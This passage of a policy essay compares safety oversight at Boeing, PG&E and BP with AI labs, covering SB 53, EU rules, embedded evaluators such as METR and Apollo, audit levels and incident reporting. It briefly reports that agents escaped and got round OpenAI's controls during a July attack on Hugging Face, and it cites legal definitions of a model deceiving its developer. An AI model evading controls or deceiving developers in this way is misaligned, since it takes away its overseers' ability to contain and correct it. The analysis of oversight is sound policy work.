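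No American passenger airliner has since crashed for either reason. This is only weak evidence that the rules worked, because such crashes were already very rare. The rules did remove the choice that had led to the trouble, but each one covers only a part or a hazard that somebody has already identified.

AI labs mostly set their own minimum safety standards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it requires. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI now has two frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company and provides for stopping development if a model becomes critically dangerous. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower framework to comply with California and EU law. It leaves out the commitment to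 stop development and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking this narrower framework.

The older framework also did not specify safeguards for critically dangerous models, though OpenAI promised in it to do so before it had one. OpenAI gave its model Astra that rating for hacking before updating the document, and chose the safeguards as the need arose. In August it promised an update. An airline could not have rewritten the 650-hour rule in this way.

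### Who approves a product

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts for the agency and bars Boeing from interfering with that work. It also requires manufacturers to tell the agency about safety-critical systems like MCAS. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees still had very different views of the company's safety culture.

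By then another 737 MAX had failed. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Nobody had recorded that the plug was opened, so no inspector knew to check it.

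The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. The fault was in the aircraft's assembly, a different weakness from the one behind the crashes. The 2020 law had mainly changed how the FAA approves designs. Ed Pierson had warned of similar problems at the same factory in 2018. Workers told investigators they had felt pressure to hurry, but the NTSB did not include this in the probable cause.

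The FAA then limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. A production cap addresses financial pressure more directly than most reforms because managers cannot sell more aircraft by rushing their workers.

Boeing cannot sell a new aircraft model without the FAA's approval, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a lab to get approval before releasing an AI model. The European Commission can ask a lab to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine labs that refuse. A state attorney general can ask a court to intervene, but usually after something has gone wrong.

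The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has the clearest power to stop a release in advance. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up other models, according to Not For Private Gain. He said the company had not resisted. Agreements with two state attorneys general allow OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security matter.

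This is the most direct legal protection from financial pressure in any of the cases, and BP's directors had no similar protection. Its value depends on what counts as a safety matter, which OpenAI has not publicly defined, and on whether the committee learns of problems in time. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. It is also unknown whether anyone told them about the escapes that preceded the July attack.

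### Linking money to safety

As part of its response to PG&E's fires, California passed a law in 2019, AB 1054, that created a fund of about $21 billion to pay wildfire claims. Utilities' shareholders and customers finance the fund. Utilities can also apply each year for a safety certificate, which requires an approved wildfire prevention plan, good standing on safety, and an executive pay plan that makes safety a priority.

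The certificate can be worth billions of dollars. If a certified utility starts a fire, regulators presume that it acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt. If they decide that it acted unreasonably, the utility must repay the fund, but normally only up to a cap. An uncertified utility has no cap, so if the fund pays $5 billion for a fire and the cap is $3 billion, the certificate saves a utility at fault $2 billion. Utilities therefore have a strong incentive to keep the certificate. But the cap also weakens a certified utility's reason to take care, much as limited assets do in Shavell's model.

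The incentive works only if the state is willing to refuse a certificate. California's utility regulator approved PG&E's first certificate in August 2019, nine months after the Camp Fire. It did so within three weeks of the application and without inviting comments. The next year, Long (2020), the legal director of a consumer group, urged the state to refuse PG&E's new request in *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification*. Long argued that a company just convicted of 84 counts of manslaughter could not be in good standing. PG&E was relying on a safety review from March 2019 that had checked only six of more than 60 earlier recommendations. The regulator had also found that PG&E's pay plan met the law only "minimally and conditionally". PG&E got its certificate in January 2021.

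Six months later, a tree fell on one of PG&E's local power lines in the Feather River canyon, where the Camp Fire had also begun. A worker took about ten hours to reach the site after the company learned of an outage. The resulting Dixie Fire burned about 963,000 acres and destroyed more than 1,300 buildings, including much of the town of Greenville, and one firefighter died.

A tree started the Dixie Fire, whereas a worn hook had caused the Camp Fire. Trees had also started most of the 2017 fires for which PG&E paid a settlement. After the Dixie Fire, PG&E set lines in dangerous areas to switch off almost instantly after a fault. The company reports that these lines started about two-thirds fewer fires in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020. If so, the improvement came largely from a technical change that PG&E made after another disaster, and it is hard to tell how much the certificate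 contributed.

AI has no safety certificate that affects what a lab must pay after an accident. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a lab that takes in $68 billion a year. A fine that large would be comparable to the gain from an early release.

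### Outsiders inside the company

Courts and companies also appointed outsiders to monitor safety. In 2007 BP hired an independent expert to follow up the Baker panel's recommendations, but his work covered its American refineries, not its offshore rigs. PG&E had a court-appointed monitor from 2017 to 2022 as part of its probation for the San Bruno explosion. The Camp Fire and the Dixie Fire both happened during that period.

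Judge Alsup kept adding conditions to PG&E's probation, including better records of transmission tower parts and outside checks on inspections. In a 2020 order that Long quotes, he wrote that PG&E had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to pay for dividends, bonuses and political contributions. When the probation ended, he counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during those five years and concluded that the effort to reform the company had failed. A monitor with a judge's authority can thus expose years of neglect and still be unable to make up for it quickly.

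In AI, the outsiders are there by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR would have access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These terms are known in most detail:

| Assessor | Staff and time | Access | Publishing rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can remove narrow categories of information |
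| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, but OpenAI must confirm anything learned only from its staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

According to Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, Anthropic may remove information such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this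 looked much like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

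These restrictions matter because of how the earlier failures were discovered. At Texas City, workers told consultants about dangers that the injury figures did not show. An assessor who sees only selected tests could find a flaw in a model but miss a manager's decision to skip a test.

Letting outside evaluators work inside a lab is a real improvement on having them test only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessment. It will give its uncensored findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit and can also bring disputes to that committee.

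METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR found that the company's report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

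Outsiders cannot always check METR's reasons for its conclusions. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four labs earlier that year, nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted.

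A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the removals. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. Speeding up rivals could be dangerous as well as costly to Anthropic, so the refusal may also have had a safety reason. But the refusal shows that competition can limit what the public learns about a lab's safety even when the lab lets inspectors in.

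Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR shares a building with some lab employees, acknowledges close social ties to others, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, though it had announced about $71 million in funding commitments a month earlier. The point about authority is the strongest. PG&E could not dismiss its monitor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and would mainly suffer some damage to its reputation.

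### Proposals for independent audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more formal system. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best that AI assessors were doing when the proposal appeared in January 2026. It relies heavily on what the company tells them.
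- Level 2 involves more private information and a broader look at the company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any important way.

The proposed access includes records of a lab's decisions and of how it divides its computing power, as well as interviews with staff. Auditors with this access could check whether money influenced a safety decision, as the CSB could at BP.

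Audits are also subject to financial pressure, because a company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Governments could encourage audits by requiring them of labs that sell to the state. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from it, but these contributors also know better than most people what assessors currently cannot see.

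### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

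The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so this law would have required OpenAI to report it only if it fitted the rule on deception or another narrow category. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company or made a catastrophe much more likely.

In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These rules fit the July attack better, but the AI Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and most of the agents' activity came from such a model. Both laws are therefore weakest for accidents inside a lab that have not yet hurt anyone, though these accidents give the earliest warning. An oil company using its industry's indicators would at least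 record a leak that injured nobody.

### An accident investigator for AI

The NTSB and the CSB investigate accidents but do not write safety rules or fine companies, so they have no rules of their own to defend. They can demand documents and testimony, and they publish what they find. The United States has no comparable agency for AI.

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI let them. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but he is suing OpenAI and has to argue one side. A company facing a lawsuit also has good reason to say as little as possible. By contrast, the law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate.

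After the attack, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, covering what questions to answer, what access they would need and how to share the results. METR's president gave evidence to the US Senate. An official body could use much the same methods but would not need an invitation. It could also ask why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July and see the internal messages from the days before.
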